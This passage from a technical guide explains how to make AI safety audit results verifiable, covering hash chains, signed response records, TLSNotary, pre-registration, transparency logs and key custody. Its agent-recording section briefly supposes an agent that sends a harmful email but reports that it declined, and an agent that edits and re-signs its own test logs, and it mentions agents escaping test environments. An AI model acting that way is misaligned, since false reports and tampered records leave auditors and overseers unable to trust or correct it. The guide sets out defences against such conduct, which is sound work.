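To expose this, the server can build a hash chain. It cuts the answer into blocks $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of 256 bytes each, with a shorter last block if necessary. With $d$ as the request digest and $N$ as the nonce, it computes

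$$h_0 = H(d \,\|\, N), \qquad h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, x_i)$$

The final record contains $h_n$, the number of blocks and why the answer ended, such as the model finishing or reaching the length limit. The auditor computes the same chain from the text it received. If anyone removed, changed or reordered a block, the last value will differ from $h_n$. If the final record never arrives, the auditor marks the answer as incomplete and does not count it as a refusal. Fixed blocks work better than the pieces in which the text arrives, because a gateway may merge small pieces, which would break the chain even if the text is unchanged.

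A single digest of the whole answer would also expose a missing ending, but the chain helps when a connection breaks. The server can sign $h_i$ at intervals, such as after every fourth block, so the auditor can prove what the model had written up to the last of these checkpoints. Each checkpoint needs a label that distinguishes it from a final record. Otherwise, a gateway could cut the answer at block four and present the checkpoint as the end.

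### Checking the record for case 417

The auditor sends its cases in random order, and case 417 happens to be the 82nd request. The server returns an envelope with this content (the digests are made up and shortened):

```json
{
  "type": "final-response-record",
  "run": "r-5520",
  "sequence": 82,
  "nonce": "c41f...09be",
  "request_digest": "7a90...e213",
  "output_digest": "e5d8...4b7c",
  "blocks": 9,
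  "end": "model finished",
  "model": "model-3.2, commitment 91bb...a06f",
  "settings": {"temperature": 1.0, "max_tokens": 800},
  "time": "2026-10-21T09:14:07Z",
  "key_id": "dev-serving-2026-10-b"
}
```

The output digest is the last value of the hash chain, and temperature controls the randomness of the model's outputs. The case number is omitted because the developer does not need to know it. The auditor's files link the nonce to case 417.

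The auditor makes seven checks in order:

1. The envelope has the expected type, and its signature verifies under the agreed algorithm with the public key that the auditor already holds for that key identifier.
2. The nonce is the one that the auditor generated for this request, and no other record contains it.
3. The digest of the stored request matches the request digest.
4. The hash chain over the stored answer ends in the output digest after nine blocks.
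5. The sequence number follows the previous one.
6. The model and settings match what the two sides agreed.
7. The time is within a few minutes of the auditor's clock.

If a gateway replaces the email with a refusal but does not change the record, the first three checks pass and the fourth fails. If the gateway also writes a new output digest into the record, the first check fails instead.

If the gateway replays a signed refusal saved from an earlier attempt at case 417, the signature verifies, but the second check fails because the nonce is old.

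In a third scenario, an engineer at the developer leaves a 20-token limit in the front end's configuration. The auditor's request arrives unchanged and the server signs the answer it produced, so the first five checks pass. The sixth fails because the record lists a limit of 20 instead of 800. This check depends on the server reporting its settings truthfully. A server that wrote 800 while applying 20, or named a model it hadn't used, would pass all seven checks, though an answer that stops mid-sentence might make the auditor suspicious.

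A regulator can repeat most of these checks later from the auditor's files. It can search all the records for duplicate nonces, but it has to take the auditor's word for when each nonce was generated. It can't repeat the seventh check, which needs a trustworthy clock reading from the day of the run.

### What developers sign today

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a similar record for every response from a commercial model. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. The IETF has not endorsed it, and its stated expiry date was 2 October 2026. Under the proposal, the server signs digests of the prompt, the output and the model's weights, along with the model version, time, nonce, sequence number and key identifier. Customers fetch the public key from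 a standard web address. The signature also refers to signed statements about the deployment, the weights and the training data.

The draft would need changes before an auditor could rely on it, though all of them look easy to make. Its request digest covers only the prompt and appears to be optional, and the record has no field for sampling settings. The server supplies the nonce, and the customer checks only that it hasn't seen that nonce before, so a gateway could still collect answers in advance. The draft doesn't define what the sequence number counts or set a canonical form for the signed data. The checker has to rebuild that data from the response's body and headers, but the listed headers omit the model version and the deployment's identifier.

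Sharif also states that no production system signs individual outputs in a way that ties them to a specific model version and training data. The claim is plausible, but Sharif is promoting a remedy, and the claim would still be true if an API signed its answers without tying them to the training data.

Claude's API returns a field called `signature`, but a third party can't use it to verify the answers that an auditor scores. The field accompanies each "thinking block", the part of a response that holds the model's reasoning before its answer. Anthropic describes it as an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which customers pass back unchanged as a conversation continues. AWS's *Thinking encryption* says that Claude on Amazon's cloud uses the field to verify that Claude generated a block when the block comes back to the API. Only the API can perform this check, and the field covers the reasoning,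 not the answer. In May 2026, the cryptographer Matthew Green found, in Cryptography Engineering's *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*, that the field seemed to contain encrypted data with a tamper check but no signature, and that the API accepted unaltered blocks in other sessions. Anthropic has since described a stricter rule for some accounts, where the API returns an error if the customer has changed the messages before a thinking block. This rule protects the API against altered conversations but doesn't give the customer evidence to show a third party.

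Anthropic has gone further inside its own network, reporting on 19 October 2026 that it now signs all of its internal token traffic, the stream of text pieces that its systems pass to one another. The signing came out of a project to check that outputs come from a specific set of weights, which later sections cover. It has caught one fault so far, which Anthropic calls benign and extremely rare. This is modest evidence that a large service can check signatures constantly without many false alarms, although Anthropic doesn't give the volume of traffic. Internal signing protects traffic between the model and the front end. Anthropic doesn't say whether it will let outside auditors check the signatures, or whether they are true digital signatures or MACs, which an outsider couldn't use as proof.

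Developers may not want to give customers signatures that anyone can verify, because each customer would then have lasting proof of any embarrassing answer they received. Sharif presents this as a benefit, since a provider could no longer deny what its model wrote. The developer would also benefit, because nobody could attribute an invented answer to a service that signs everything. A developer could sign responses only for auditors, but the request for a signature would then identify the traffic as a test.

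### Proving a transcript without the developer's help

If the developer won't sign, the auditor can still produce evidence for others by changing who holds the TLS keys. An ordinary TLS session doesn't let the auditor prove to a third party where an answer came from, as *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024) notes. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way for users to prove where such data came from without any change to the server. TLSNotary is an open-source protocol with the same aim.

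In TLSNotary, the auditor connects to the developer's API together with a second party, the notary. During the handshake they split the session keys so that neither holds a complete key. They encrypt case 417 and check the reply using secure multi-party computation (MPC), which lets each side contribute a secret and learn only the agreed result. The notary doesn't see any readable text, and the auditor can't forge an answer because it can't make a valid integrity tag alone. Once the auditor has committed to the transcript, the notary signs a statement that the session was genuine. The auditor can later show a regulator the exchange about case 417 while hiding other parts of the transcript, such as its account key.

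The server needs no new software, and TLSNotary describes the protocol as transparent to the server. The developer therefore doesn't have to cooperate, and using the method doesn't necessarily reveal that the traffic is a test.

A relying party has to trust the notary not to collude with the auditor, because together they hold complete keys and could invent any answer. A regulator can avoid this by acting as the notary itself. TLSNotary (2023) instead suggests requiring statements from several notaries, so that only one has to be honest. This works well for data that stays the same across sessions, such as a bank balance. But a language model may answer case 417 differently each time, so if each notary joins a separate connection, each may vouch for a different answer.

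The auditor could instead divide the 1,000 cases at random among five notaries and compare the results. A batch of 200 would contain about 12 failures. If one notary helped the auditor turn ten of them into refusals, its batch would score 99% while the others scored about 94%. Only about one batch in 2,500 would have so few failures by chance. Changing two answers in each batch would be much harder to spot, but all five notaries would have to collude.

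Even with honest notaries, the proof covers only the server at the other end of the connection. If the auditor connects through a gateway, the transcript shows what the gateway sent. If the auditor connects directly, the transcript shows what the developer's server sent, including any model name in the response, but not whether that name was correct.

The software is also unfinished. PSE, the Ethereum research group that develops TLSNotary, plans a production-ready version for the second half of 2026 but has paused its work on TLS 1.3, the current version of TLS. IPTF, an Ethereum project on privacy for institutions, noted in April 2026 that existing MPC tools support only TLS 1.2 or a limited set of encryption methods in TLS 1.3. An auditor can't use them with an API that accepts neither. PSE is reviewing a simpler and faster mode that replaces the joint computation with a proxy but requires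 more trust. In such designs, the auditor usually holds the complete keys, so the proof is reliable only if the auditor can't interfere with the traffic between the proxy and the developer's server.

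## Recording the whole run and signing the score

A score can mislead even when every answer behind it has a valid signature, because the auditor decides which answers to keep. Suppose a model answers correctly 70% of the time and the auditor tests it on 1,000 independent cases. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 1000} \approx 0.0145$, or 1.45 percentage points. The best of five such runs averages 1.16 standard errors above the true rate, so reporting only that run inflates the score by about 1.7 points on average. In the hospital example, a model that refuses 94% of the time has about a 10% chance of reaching 95% in one run and about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in five.

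The gain is smaller if the auditor repeats the same cases, because the model answers some of them the same way every time. If it always gets 600 right, always gets 200 wrong and has an even chance on each of the other 200, its score varies by 0.7 points between runs, and taking the best of five runs adds about 0.8 points. That is still close to the one extra point the model in the running example needs for a sale.

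### Announcing, numbering and closing the run

To rule out this kind of selection, the auditor has to account for the runs and attempts that it doesn't report. It signs and publishes an announcement before it sends the first request. The announcement contains the run's identifier, the digest of the suite manifest, the developer's model commitment, the number of attempts per case, and the rules for retries and errors. It also contains a serial number and the digest of the auditor's previous announcement, so an auditor that shows numbers 12 and 14 has to explain what happened to 13.

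Scientists call such a plan a pre-registration. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues ask evaluators to submit one to a time-stamped repository before collecting data. Few seem to do so. The makers of falsify, an open-source tool for pre-registering AI tests, cite a June 2026 framework that found no pre-registration in 635 benchmarks, though they sell services in this area and so have a reason to stress the gap. Their tool writes the metric, pass mark, dataset digest and random seed to a small file and hashes it. In their demonstration, lowering the pass mark from 0.85 to 0.80 after locking the file makes the check fail, even though the score of 0.934 would have passed either way.

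The runner numbers each attempt and writes one log entry just before sending the request and another when the attempt ends. A runner that logged attempts only after receiving the answers could omit unfavorable ones. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), a study of language models as observers, logged every network attempt in this way, with the full request, the raw response, their digests, the times and the retry count. An interrupted run could resume only if its log matched the beginning of the frozen plan. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), which tested Claude Opus 5, was stricter, allowing one attempt per request and saving a record of each failed connection.

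Errors need this much care because they don't affect good and bad answers equally. A refusal is usually short, while a complete phishing email takes longer to write and is more likely to hit a time limit. If 12 of the 60 emails in the running example time out and the auditor drops them as technical faults, the score rises to 940 out of 988, or 95.1%, without any cheating. Retrying them could also replace some of the emails with refusals. The announcement should therefore specify in advance how to handle unfinished answers, for example by counting each one as a failure to refuse.

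The runner links the entries in a hash chain like the one the server uses for a streamed answer, starting from the digest of the announcement. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proves for a similar chain that finding two different sequences with the same final value would require breaking the hash function. Kao also stores digests instead of the data so that every entry is the same size, because the length of a record can reveal its content. In an audit, a long entry would suggest that the model had complied. The auditor should salt these digests, as it did the test cases. A Merkle tree over the entries would also work in place of the chain.

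When the run ends, the auditor signs a closing statement with the final chain value and the totals, which in this example are 1,003 attempts, 988 finished answers, 12 timeouts and 3 failed connections that the runner retried. The developer's server signs its own count of 1,000 requests, since three never reached it. *Disclosure Evidence* (2026), an Internet-Draft about logging access to data, explains that a hash chain exposes the removal of existing records but can't show that a record was never created. The auditor's log therefore isn't enough, and finding missing records takes a count from another party. The draft's later version warns that one company often runs both the logging system and the system that provides the second count, and can suppress that count. An auditor and a developer have separate systems, but if both want a high score, they could still agree on a false total before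 publishing anything.

### Finding the missing case

Suppose the auditor wants to hide the answer to case 417, the 82nd request of the run, in which the model wrote the email to the nurses.

If the auditor deletes the entries for request 82 without rebuilding the chain, the chain no longer leads to the signed final value. When the log also stores each intermediate value, a checker can find exactly where the chain breaks, as *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) describes. If the auditor instead rebuilds the whole chain without those entries, the chain is still consistent. According to the same paper, detecting this requires an anchor outside the log, such as a trusted timestamp or a signature from a key held elsewhere. The auditor should therefore publish the latest chain value every few minutes during the run. Once a value that covers request 82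 is public, the auditor can't drop the request without contradicting that value.

The auditor might leave out the case before publishing anything. The log then has records for only 999 of the 1,000 cases. A verifier can find the missing one by crossing off each salted leaf in the signed suite that has a record, which leaves only the leaf of case 417. The server's sequence numbers also jump from 81 to 83, and the auditor can't renumber them because the developer signed them.

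Resending case 417 and filing the new answer under the old number also fails, because the server numbered the new answer 1,001. The auditor could abandon the run and start another, but the first run's announcement would have no closing statement. A crash could legitimately explain the missing statement, and the auditor can support that explanation by publishing the partial log.

The auditor could still get around these safeguards by running the suite five times in private, picking the best run and then publishing an announcement as though that run were about to start. The counts and the chain would be correct, but the dates would be wrong.

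### Proving when the run took place

A digest shows that a plan hasn't changed since someone hashed it, but it doesn't show when that was. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which sealed its research plans with eleven recorded digests, states this limit. *Layered Mutability* (2026) acknowledges that readers must take the researchers' word for the date of its plan, which was saved in a private code repository. *Contract-Explicit Evaluation* (2026) reports freezing three plans without a third-party timestamp as late as November.

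The internet standard RFC 3161 provides such timestamps. The auditor sends the digest of its announcement to a timestamp authority, which adds the current time, signs both and returns the result as a token. The authority never sees the announcement itself. Anyone who trusts the authority's clock and key then knows that the announcement existed no later than that time. Receipts from falsify include such a token, with a warning that it doesn't show that the run happened afterwards.

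An auditor whose developer signs responses can close this gap by deriving its nonces from the token. Let $T$ be the token, $s$ a secret random number and $j$ the number of the attempt. The runner sends

$$N_j = H(T \,\|\, s \,\|\, j)$$

Nobody could compute $N_j$ before the authority issued $T$, because $T$ contains the authority's signature. Since the server signs each answer together with its nonce, every signed answer is newer than the announcement. The secret $s$ prevents a gateway from predicting the nonces, and the auditor reveals $s$ after the run so that others can check the nonces. A second token, on the closing statement, sets the latest possible time for the answers. An auditor that runs the suite in private can no longer publish those answers, because they have the wrong nonces, but it can still use what it learned to choose a flattering pass mark or grading rule.

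### Transparency logs

Even with timestamps, an auditor can make five announcements, all with valid tokens, and show only one. To guard against this, the announcements have to go into a transparency log, a public append-only record whose operator can't remove or change an entry without risking discovery. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, 2021) describes the logs that browsers use to check websites' certificates. These logs don't prevent anyone from issuing a bad certificate, but they let the affected parties find it.

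The log is a Merkle tree that grows, and its operator regularly signs the current size and root. When the auditor submits an announcement, it gets back an inclusion proof. A consistency proof shows that a newer tree still contains everything in an older one. Suppose the log held four entries when the hospital chain saved its root, $R_4$, and now holds eight. The new root is

$$R_8 = H(1 \,\|\, R_4 \,\|\, D)$$

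where $D$ is the digest that covers entries five to eight. The operator sends $D$, and the hospital chain combines it with its saved $R_4$ and checks that the result is the new root. If the operator had altered the second entry, the left half of the new tree would no longer hash to $R_4$, and the operator couldn't find any $D$ that gave the right result. Other sizes need a few more digests, but the proof stays short even for millions of entries.

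A dishonest operator could keep two trees, one with all five announcements for the regulator and one with a single announcement for the hospital chain. Each tree would pass its own consistency checks. Independent organisations called witnesses guard against this. Each witness stores the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking the consistency proof between the two. If readers require signatures from three of five witnesses, the operator can't get both trees accepted unless at least one witness signs both.

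The hospital chain, or a monitoring service it trusts, still has to read the log, look for every entry made with the auditor's key, and ask about runs that never closed.

The most accessible public log is Rekor, run by Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a cheaper redesign, version 2, in October 2025, and a release the following month turned on witnessing. Sigstore planned to make version 2 the default but now says version 1 will remain the default for the foreseeable future. It hopes to limit disruption, since version 2 requires changes to users' software and the coming move to quantum-resistant signatures will require more. Auditors can already choose version 2.

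Version 2 returns the inclusion proof on upload, and the auditor should keep that proof with its files. It no longer supplies timestamps, so these must come from a separate authority. It also has no search index, and its entry for a signed envelope contains a digest instead of the full statement. A monitor could therefore detect that the auditor had signed something, but not that it was an announcement, which makes the serial numbers more useful.

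Vulners' *Cosign verification accepts any valid Rekor entry under certain conditions* describes a flaw in Sigstore's signing tool, Cosign. Before versions 2.6.2 and 3.0.4, Cosign could accept a file with a log entry for something else. A checker therefore has to confirm that the entry contains the announcement's digest.

The IETF's alternative, SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), is a set of specifications for logs of signed statements, so an auditor would need to find or run a service that follows them. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out the overall design, which became a proposed standard in June. In late November, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed the interface to such a service as approved and in the publication queue. The page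 also lists 39 related documents, including drafts on pre-run evaluation criteria, third-party measurements and records of agent runs. These are individual proposals that the working group hasn't adopted.

### From the answers to the published score

The closing statement fixes the answers, but the 94.0% also depends on how the auditor scored them. The auditor therefore signs a scoring record containing the digests of the scoring code and its container image, the final chain value that identifies the answers, the verdict for each case and the total. A regulator with access to the answers can run the same code and compare the verdicts one by one. If the scorer is an ordinary program with no randomness, all 1,000 verdicts should match.

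*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a similar record for a language model that assesses funding applications. An outsider could check that the model used the approved rubric and prompt, that it assessed the file the applicant submitted, and that nobody changed its verdict afterwards. The design depends on attested hardware, which a later section covers.

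When the scorer is a language model, running it again may give different verdicts. If 1% of verdicts change, regrading all 1,000 answers would produce about ten differences even if everyone were honest. A dishonest auditor would have to change the same number to close the hospital chain's one-point gap. The auditor should therefore keep the grader's full replies and, if possible, get the grader's provider to sign them, as the developer signs the model's answers. A regulator can then recompute the total from the original replies and read the disputed ones itself. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) comes close to this, though without signatures, by publishing the judge's verdict texts, the tests, and a script that reproduces all 1,642 candidate scores from the run records.

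Auditors also make honest mistakes. If an auditor finds that the scoring code counted "I can't see why not" as a refusal, they should publish a new scoring record that refers to the old one and explains the change. *Contract-Explicit Evaluation* treats its research plan this way, recording changes in a public amendment log and leaving the frozen version unchanged.

For the final result, the auditor can use a format from in-toto, an open framework for signed statements about how people build and test software. Its test-result statement for the running example could look like this, with made-up digests and short labels in place of the web addresses that identify the format:

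```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto statement, version 1",
  "subject": [
    {"name": "model-3.2", "digest": {"sha256": "91bb...a06f"}}
  ],
  "predicateType": "test-result, version 0.1",
  "predicate": {
    "result": "FAILED",
    "configuration": [
      {"name": "suite-manifest", "digest": {"sha256": "d02e...71c4"}},
      {"name": "run-r-5520-close", "digest": {"sha256": "38fa...c95d"}},
      {"name": "scoring-record", "digest": {"sha256": "a6b1...02e8"}}
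    ],
    "passedTests": ["case-0001", "case-0002", "..."],
    "failedTests": ["case-0417", "..."]
  }
}
```

The subject is the thing tested, here the model commitment. The configuration lists what the test depended on, and the result is FAILED because 94.0% is below the 95% pass mark. The auditor signs the statement in a DSSE envelope. The format has no field for a percentage, so a reader has to count the passed and failed cases or look in the scoring record. If a system card quotes "about 95%", anyone can compare that with the signed result.

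### Recording what an agent did

If the log is in the same container as the agent under test, the agent can edit it like any other file. If the signing key is there too, the agent can sign the edited version. Moving only the key out of the container doesn't help if the signing program signs whatever file the container sends it. AI agents got out of their test environments several times in 2026, so auditors should assume an agent can change anything within its reach.

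The recorder therefore belongs on a separate machine, between the agent and its tools. When the agent issues a command, the recorder logs it, passes it on, and stores the result before the agent receives it. The agent's container can send requests to the recorder but can't read or rewrite the log. At the end of the test, the auditor stops the container, hashes its disk from outside, and copies the files to a fresh machine for scoring. These steps are needed because the agent may have altered the software in the container.

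Suppose case 417 gives the agent an email tool, and the agent sends the email to the nurses but reports that it declined. A recorder in front of the mail server will have the message, but a log built from the agent's own account might not. ECP, the proposed common format for agent tests, has this weakness because its record of tool calls comes from software that wraps the agent. Wattamwar and colleagues also note that the record includes the name and arguments of each call but not what the tool returned. Signing the record would preserve it but not make it more reliable.

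*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) presents an experimental system that packages an entire agent run with a DSSE signature, an RFC 3161 timestamp and an entry in a Merkle log. In ten test scenarios, it recorded every expected model call and every call made through a common tool protocol, but it captured only about 65% of the kinds of evidence the scenarios should have produced, because it doesn't yet record some types of event. Its checker rejected all three kinds of tampering tested. The system can also replay a run using the stored model answers, but only two of ten workloads with tools ran to the end, because it doesn't yet substitute stored tool responses. For now, a regulator would do better to score the saved record than to try to rerun the agent. Seyedkazemi Ardebili warns that whoever controls the signing key can sign a false record that no later check would detect.

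### What current tools sign

Signing is rare in the tools that evaluators use today. In June 2026, Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the official documentation of eleven products that record what AI agents do, including LangSmith, Langfuse and MLflow. None offered cryptographic protection against changes to stored records. Amazon's cloud can sign digests of its API call logs, but the signatures don't cover the prompts and answers of an agent run. Seyedkazemi Ardebili is promoting a rival system, but anyone can check these claims against the documentation.

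ECP is no further along. Wattamwar and colleagues say the current release produces unsigned reports that anyone handling them could edit. They plan to add digests of the manifest, the agent's version and the model identifiers, and separate signatures over the report. They also plan a sealed manifest that would hide the expected answers from the team building the agent but still let the software check them.

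An outside add-on for Inspect AI, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, is based on the same format as falsify. In falsify-inspect's *PRML pre-registration integration for Inspect AI eval logs*, the user commits to a threshold, such as a 95% refusal rate, before the run and checks the log against it afterwards. This would reveal a changed pass mark but not a changed answer. The format is also new and largely one person's work. Its developer reports writing all four implementations in a funding appeal, *independent cryptographic review of prml*, which asks for an outside expert to try to break them.

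Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets, puts a "verified" badge on some evaluation results. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* says the badge requires a valid token showing that the evaluation ran on the company's own computing service with Inspect AI. If the reader trusts Hugging Face, the badge is useful evidence that the model owner didn't invent the score or edit it after the run. The stated requirement doesn't rule out running the job five times and publishing the best result. Results that other users propose get a "community" badge instead, which doesn't require the token.

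"Verified" means something weaker on the Evaluation Cards of EvalEval, a project that collects results in a common format. According to EvalEval's *Get a verified checkmark*, an organisation earns the mark by submitting data through an account linked to its official Hugging Face page. The mark confirms who sent the number, but the organisation could have typed it in by hand.

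## Managing the keys

Anyone who copies the auditor's private key can sign a manifest, a closing statement or a score, and no checker can tell the result from the auditor's own work. A checker who mistakes a forger's public key for the auditor's will also accept the forger's signatures. An audit therefore needs rules for who holds each private key and how everyone else gets the public keys.

### Six keys and who should hold them

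| Key | Who should hold it | What a thief or a dishonest holder could forge |
|---|---|---|
| Test-suite author | The auditor's test writers, or the outside firm that wrote the cases | A manifest for an easier suite, without case 417 |
| Runner | The auditor, on the machine that sends the requests | Announcements, log entries and closing statements for runs that never took place |
| Developer's endpoint | The developer, on the machines that run the model | Answers that the model never gave, under any model name |
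| Scorer | The graders, or the company whose model does the grading | Verdicts, such as "refused" for the email in case 417 |
| Report signer | Two senior people at the auditor, on a device that is normally offline | A finished report with a score of 95.0% |
| Log | An operator independent of both sides | A second version of the log that leaves out an abandoned run |

Separate keys limit the damage from one theft. A thief who has only the report key can sign a report with a score of "95.0%", but the report refers to a scoring record, and anyone who opens that record will count 940 refusals. A thief who also has the scoring key can change the verdicts, but a regulator who reads the answers will still find the emails. If the auditor uses one key for everything, a thief who steals that one file can forge the suite, the run and the score.

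An auditor with five employees can't give every key a different custodian. It should at least keep the report key off the machine that runs the tests, since that machine constantly exchanges data with outside servers and may host an agent that tries to escape. Custody rules can't stop the developer from signing false answers with its own valid key.

### Two cases of forged signatures

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority (CA), a company that signs certificates stating which public key belongs to which website. According to *Black Tulip* (2012), Fox-IT's report on its official investigation, an intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011, reached the signing servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates and couldn't rule out more. Attackers used one of them to impersonate Google to roughly 300,000 users, nearly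 all in Iran.

DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a sealed device that signs data without releasing the key, and staff activated each key with a smartcard. However, some servers signed lists of revoked certificates automatically, so the keys they used were active. Anyone who controlled such a server could have the HSM sign other things too, so the intruder didn't need to copy a key.

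DigiNotar noticed the problem on 19 July, after staff restored a broken automated test that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records. It revoked the false certificates it knew about and thought it had contained the incident. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticises the company for not telling customers or authorities at once. The public found out on 28 August, when a Gmail user posted a warning from Chrome, which ran an extra check on Google's certificates. No one could tell from DigiNotar's logs which certificates were genuine, because the logs were on the compromised servers and someone had tampered with them. The Dutch government and most browser makers stopped trusting the whole company, and a court declared it bankrupt on 20 September.

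In 2023, a group linked to China forged login tokens for Microsoft's email service using a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, found that the group entered mailboxes at 22 organisations and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The key was for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the software that checked tokens meant it also worked for business and government accounts. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced such keys by hand and stopped doing so that year after a major outage linked to the manual process. It also had no alert for keys that were too old.

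The State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert that its own staff had written. The alert used a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only with a premium service. Nine months later, Microsoft was still investigating 46 theories and did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

The forged certificates and tokens carried valid signatures, so checking signatures could not expose them. People found both forgeries by looking at separate records, such as DigiNotar's office files and the State Department's access log. An auditor can do the same with little effort. Once a week, someone without access to the signing keys can compare everything in the public log under the auditor's keys with the statements the auditor meant to sign. This works only if relying parties reject statements that are missing from the log, since someone who stole a key could otherwise give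 a forged report directly to the hospital chain. The auditor should also get an alert when the comparison fails to run, because DigiNotar's test was not working when the intruder broke in.

### How a checker learns the right public key

The auditor and the developer can list the digest of each public key on a page of the audit contract that both of them sign. Neither can then deny owning its key. The hospital chain isn't a party to the contract, so the auditor has to attach that page to its report.

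A certificate lets the chain rely on a certificate authority (CA) instead. But browsers trust many CAs, and a false certificate from any of them can fool a user, as happened to Google's users in Iran. The contract should therefore name the one CA whose certificates count. The model-signing tool that Red Hat describes accepts CA certificates, but it also accepts a bare key or a certificate that the signer issued to itself. A stranger can't identify the key's owner from either of these alone, and would need a contract or some other separate confirmation.

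A developer can also list its current keys in a file, called a key set, at a fixed web address, as Sharif's draft for signed model outputs proposes. This is convenient when keys change often. However, whoever controls the web server decides which keys the file lists and could show different files to different visitors.

If key owners enter each new key in a transparency log, everyone can see the same list and tell when a key has been replaced. The log doesn't verify who owns a key, so an impostor could add one too.

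These methods work best together. The contract specifies one long-lived root key for each side. Each side signs its working keys with its root key and logs every working key before using it.

### When only the developer publishes its key

Suppose the auditor skips all this and takes the endpoint key from the developer's website. On 21 October, it receives the signed record for case 417, which names the key `dev-serving-2026-10-b`. In January, the hospital chain asks to see the evidence. By then, the developer has put a different key on its website under the same name. The chain downloads that key and the signature on the email fails to verify, so it looks as if the auditor invented the answer.

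The developer can also write a refusal to case 417, copy the original nonce and date, and sign the new record with the replacement key. Verification will then accept the false record and reject the true one.

An honest developer could cause similar trouble by following Sharif's draft, which recommends keeping the old key in the public set for 30 days after a key change and then moving it to the developer's own archive. A regulator investigating in 2029 would have to ask the developer for the key. A developer that regretted its answers could also abuse the draft's rule for stolen keys by reporting a theft. The developer would then remove the key at once, and customers would have to reject outputs signed with it, with no stated exception for answers from before the theft.

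The developer has to commit to the key, either by signing it with the root key named in the contract or by logging it under that root key. It isn't enough for the auditor to save a copy of the key set and get a trusted timestamp for it, because the timestamp would show only that the file existed in October, and the auditor could have written the file itself. The contract should also say that a report of theft doesn't cancel records that were already in the public log unless the developer shows that the theft came first, in which case the auditor repeats the run.

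### From generation to expiry

A signer should generate its important keys inside an HSM, so that no copy ever exists on an ordinary computer. Attested hardware, which a later section covers, can generate keys in a similar way. Sharif proposes three levels: a root key that stays in an HSM for years, keys that last for months and sign statements about models and deployments, and keys that last for days or weeks and sign individual answers. If someone steals one of the short-lived keys, the developer can replace it without changing the root key that everyone else relies on.

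To avoid DigiNotar's mistake, the auditor should keep the report key inactive except when two people are present to use it. The endpoint key has to stay active, so the HSM or the program in front of it should accept only response records and keep its own count of signatures. If the HSM has made 1,020 signatures but the developer's server reports 1,000 answers, someone should explain the 20 extra signatures.

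Each working key also needs a limited purpose. For example, a certificate might allow the runner's key to sign only announcements and closing statements for one audit between 19 October and 30 November. A checker must reject a scoring record signed with that key, even though the signature is mathematically correct. In Microsoft's case, one shared list contained both consumer and business keys, and the libraries that checked signatures didn't properly distinguish them. Developers of checking software should test it with a valid signature from the wrong kind of key.

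A six-week audit will probably include a key change, since Sharif recommends replacing the keys that sign answers at least monthly. Suppose the developer changes its endpoint key after request 600. It logs the new key in advance and uses both the old key and the root key to sign a handover statement that gives 600 as the old key's last sequence number. Numbering continues at 601 under the new key. A record numbered 700 but signed with the old key is then clearly a forgery or a fault. Key changes should be automatic, with an alert for keys that are too old.

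If a thief copies the runner's key on 3 November, the auditor revokes it by publishing a signed notice with that date. Records that an independent timestamp places before that date remain usable, and any later ones are suspect. Often nobody knows when the theft happened, so the auditor has to assume the earliest possible date, which may be the day it created the key. Even then, the developer's signed answers would still be good evidence, because a thief with only the runner's key couldn't have forged them.

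Keys also expire, but an expired key still produces signatures that verify, so whoever checks a signature has to enforce the expiry date. This protects them from someone who finds an old key and signs a backdated document. A regulator who checks case 417 in 2031 should therefore confirm that the key was valid on 21 October 2026. This requires the public key, proof of who owned it, the timestamp and any revocation notices. The auditor should store all of these with the record, since the developer's website won't list the key by then.

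### Sigstore's short-lived certificates

Sigstore, whose public log the previous section described, avoids most of this work by using each key for only a few minutes. When an auditor signs its report this way:

1. The signing tool generates a new key pair in the computer's memory.
2. The auditor logs in with an identity provider, a company such as Google, Microsoft or GitHub that confirms who controls an account.
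3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate that links the public key to the account name for ten minutes.
4. The tool signs the report, records the signature in the Rekor log and discards the private key.

The certificate expires after ten minutes, but a timestamp shows that the signature was made while it was valid. The tool packs the signature, the certificate and the proof from the log into one file, which the auditor can keep for later checks. In Red Hat's demonstration, the checker has to name both the expected account and identity provider; without them, a report signed by anyone with an email address would pass.

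An auditor who signs with short-lived Sigstore keys has no old signing keys for a thief to steal, and doesn't need an HSM or a revocation list for these signatures. But everyone has to trust Sigstore's certificate authority, the log and the identity provider. A criminal who takes over the auditor's account can sign as the auditor, and so can a dishonest identity provider. This creates a conflict of interest if the audited company is also the identity provider. For example, an auditor of Google's models who logs in with a Google account gives Google the technical means to impersonate the auditor. The false certificate would appear in the public log, but someone would have to look for it. The auditor should therefore choose an identity provider with no stake in the audit's result.

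Short-lived certificates are best for documents that the auditor signs once, such as the manifest, the announcement and the report. They are awkward for the developer's endpoint, which signs answers all day. An eight-hour run would need at least 48 certificates, and a failure at Sigstore could interrupt the test.

### Requiring both sides to sign

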